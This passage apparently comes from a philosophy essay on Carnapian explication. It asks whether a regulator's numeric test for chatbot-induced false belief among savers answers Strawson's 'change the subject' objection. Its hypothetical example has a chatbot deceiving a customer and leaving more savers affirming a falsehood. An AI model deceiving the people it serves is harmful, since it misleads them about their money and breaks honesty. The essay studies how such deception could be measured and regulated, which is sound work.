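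The philosopher Peter Strawson objected that replacing an everyday concept with a scientific one does not solve a philosophical problem about the everyday concept, but is only "to change the subject". Carnap replied that many such problems arise only because ordinary language is imprecise, so it may not matter if the original question is lost. But Strawson also argued that someone who offers a replacement has to show how it relates to the original concept, which is a fair demand on the evaluator. It would hardly matter that 41 per cent of one group and 22 per cent of the other affirmed the falsehood if their answers had nothing to do with what they believed.

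The evaluator can partly meet it by trying the test on clear cases, such as a forged certificate stating that the government will repay every saver, and an obvious joke. If the test returned yes for the joke or no for the certificate, he would have to change the test. Fine's requirement that sharpening preserve truth values supports this check, because it implies that clear cases should keep their verdicts. The evaluator could also find out whether messages that raise ratings lead savers to move their reserves into the fund. If they do, his replacement is fruitful as well as exact.

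But exactness is not always an improvement. Schwitzgebel offers his account of belief as an explication, and it leaves people like Mara in between believing and not believing. He thinks flexible talk about belief is more useful than insisting on a yes-or-no answer in every case. That is probably true for a friend trying to understand Mara, but a regulator who has to treat competing companies alike has more need of a fixed rule.

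The regulator's aim is also more modest than Carnap's. Brun (2015) distinguishes reworking a concept for theoretical purposes, which he calls explication, from making it more exact for purely practical reasons. A regulator needs only the second. He can adopt a threshold of 60 without claiming to have discovered anything about the nature of belief, just as legislators can set a speed limit without settling what speed is dangerous. This answers the objection as long as he wants to know which chatbots tend to leave customers affirming falsehoods. But if Mara complains that the chatbot deceived her, he changes the subject by replying that it raised the proportion of savers who affirm *p* by 19 points.
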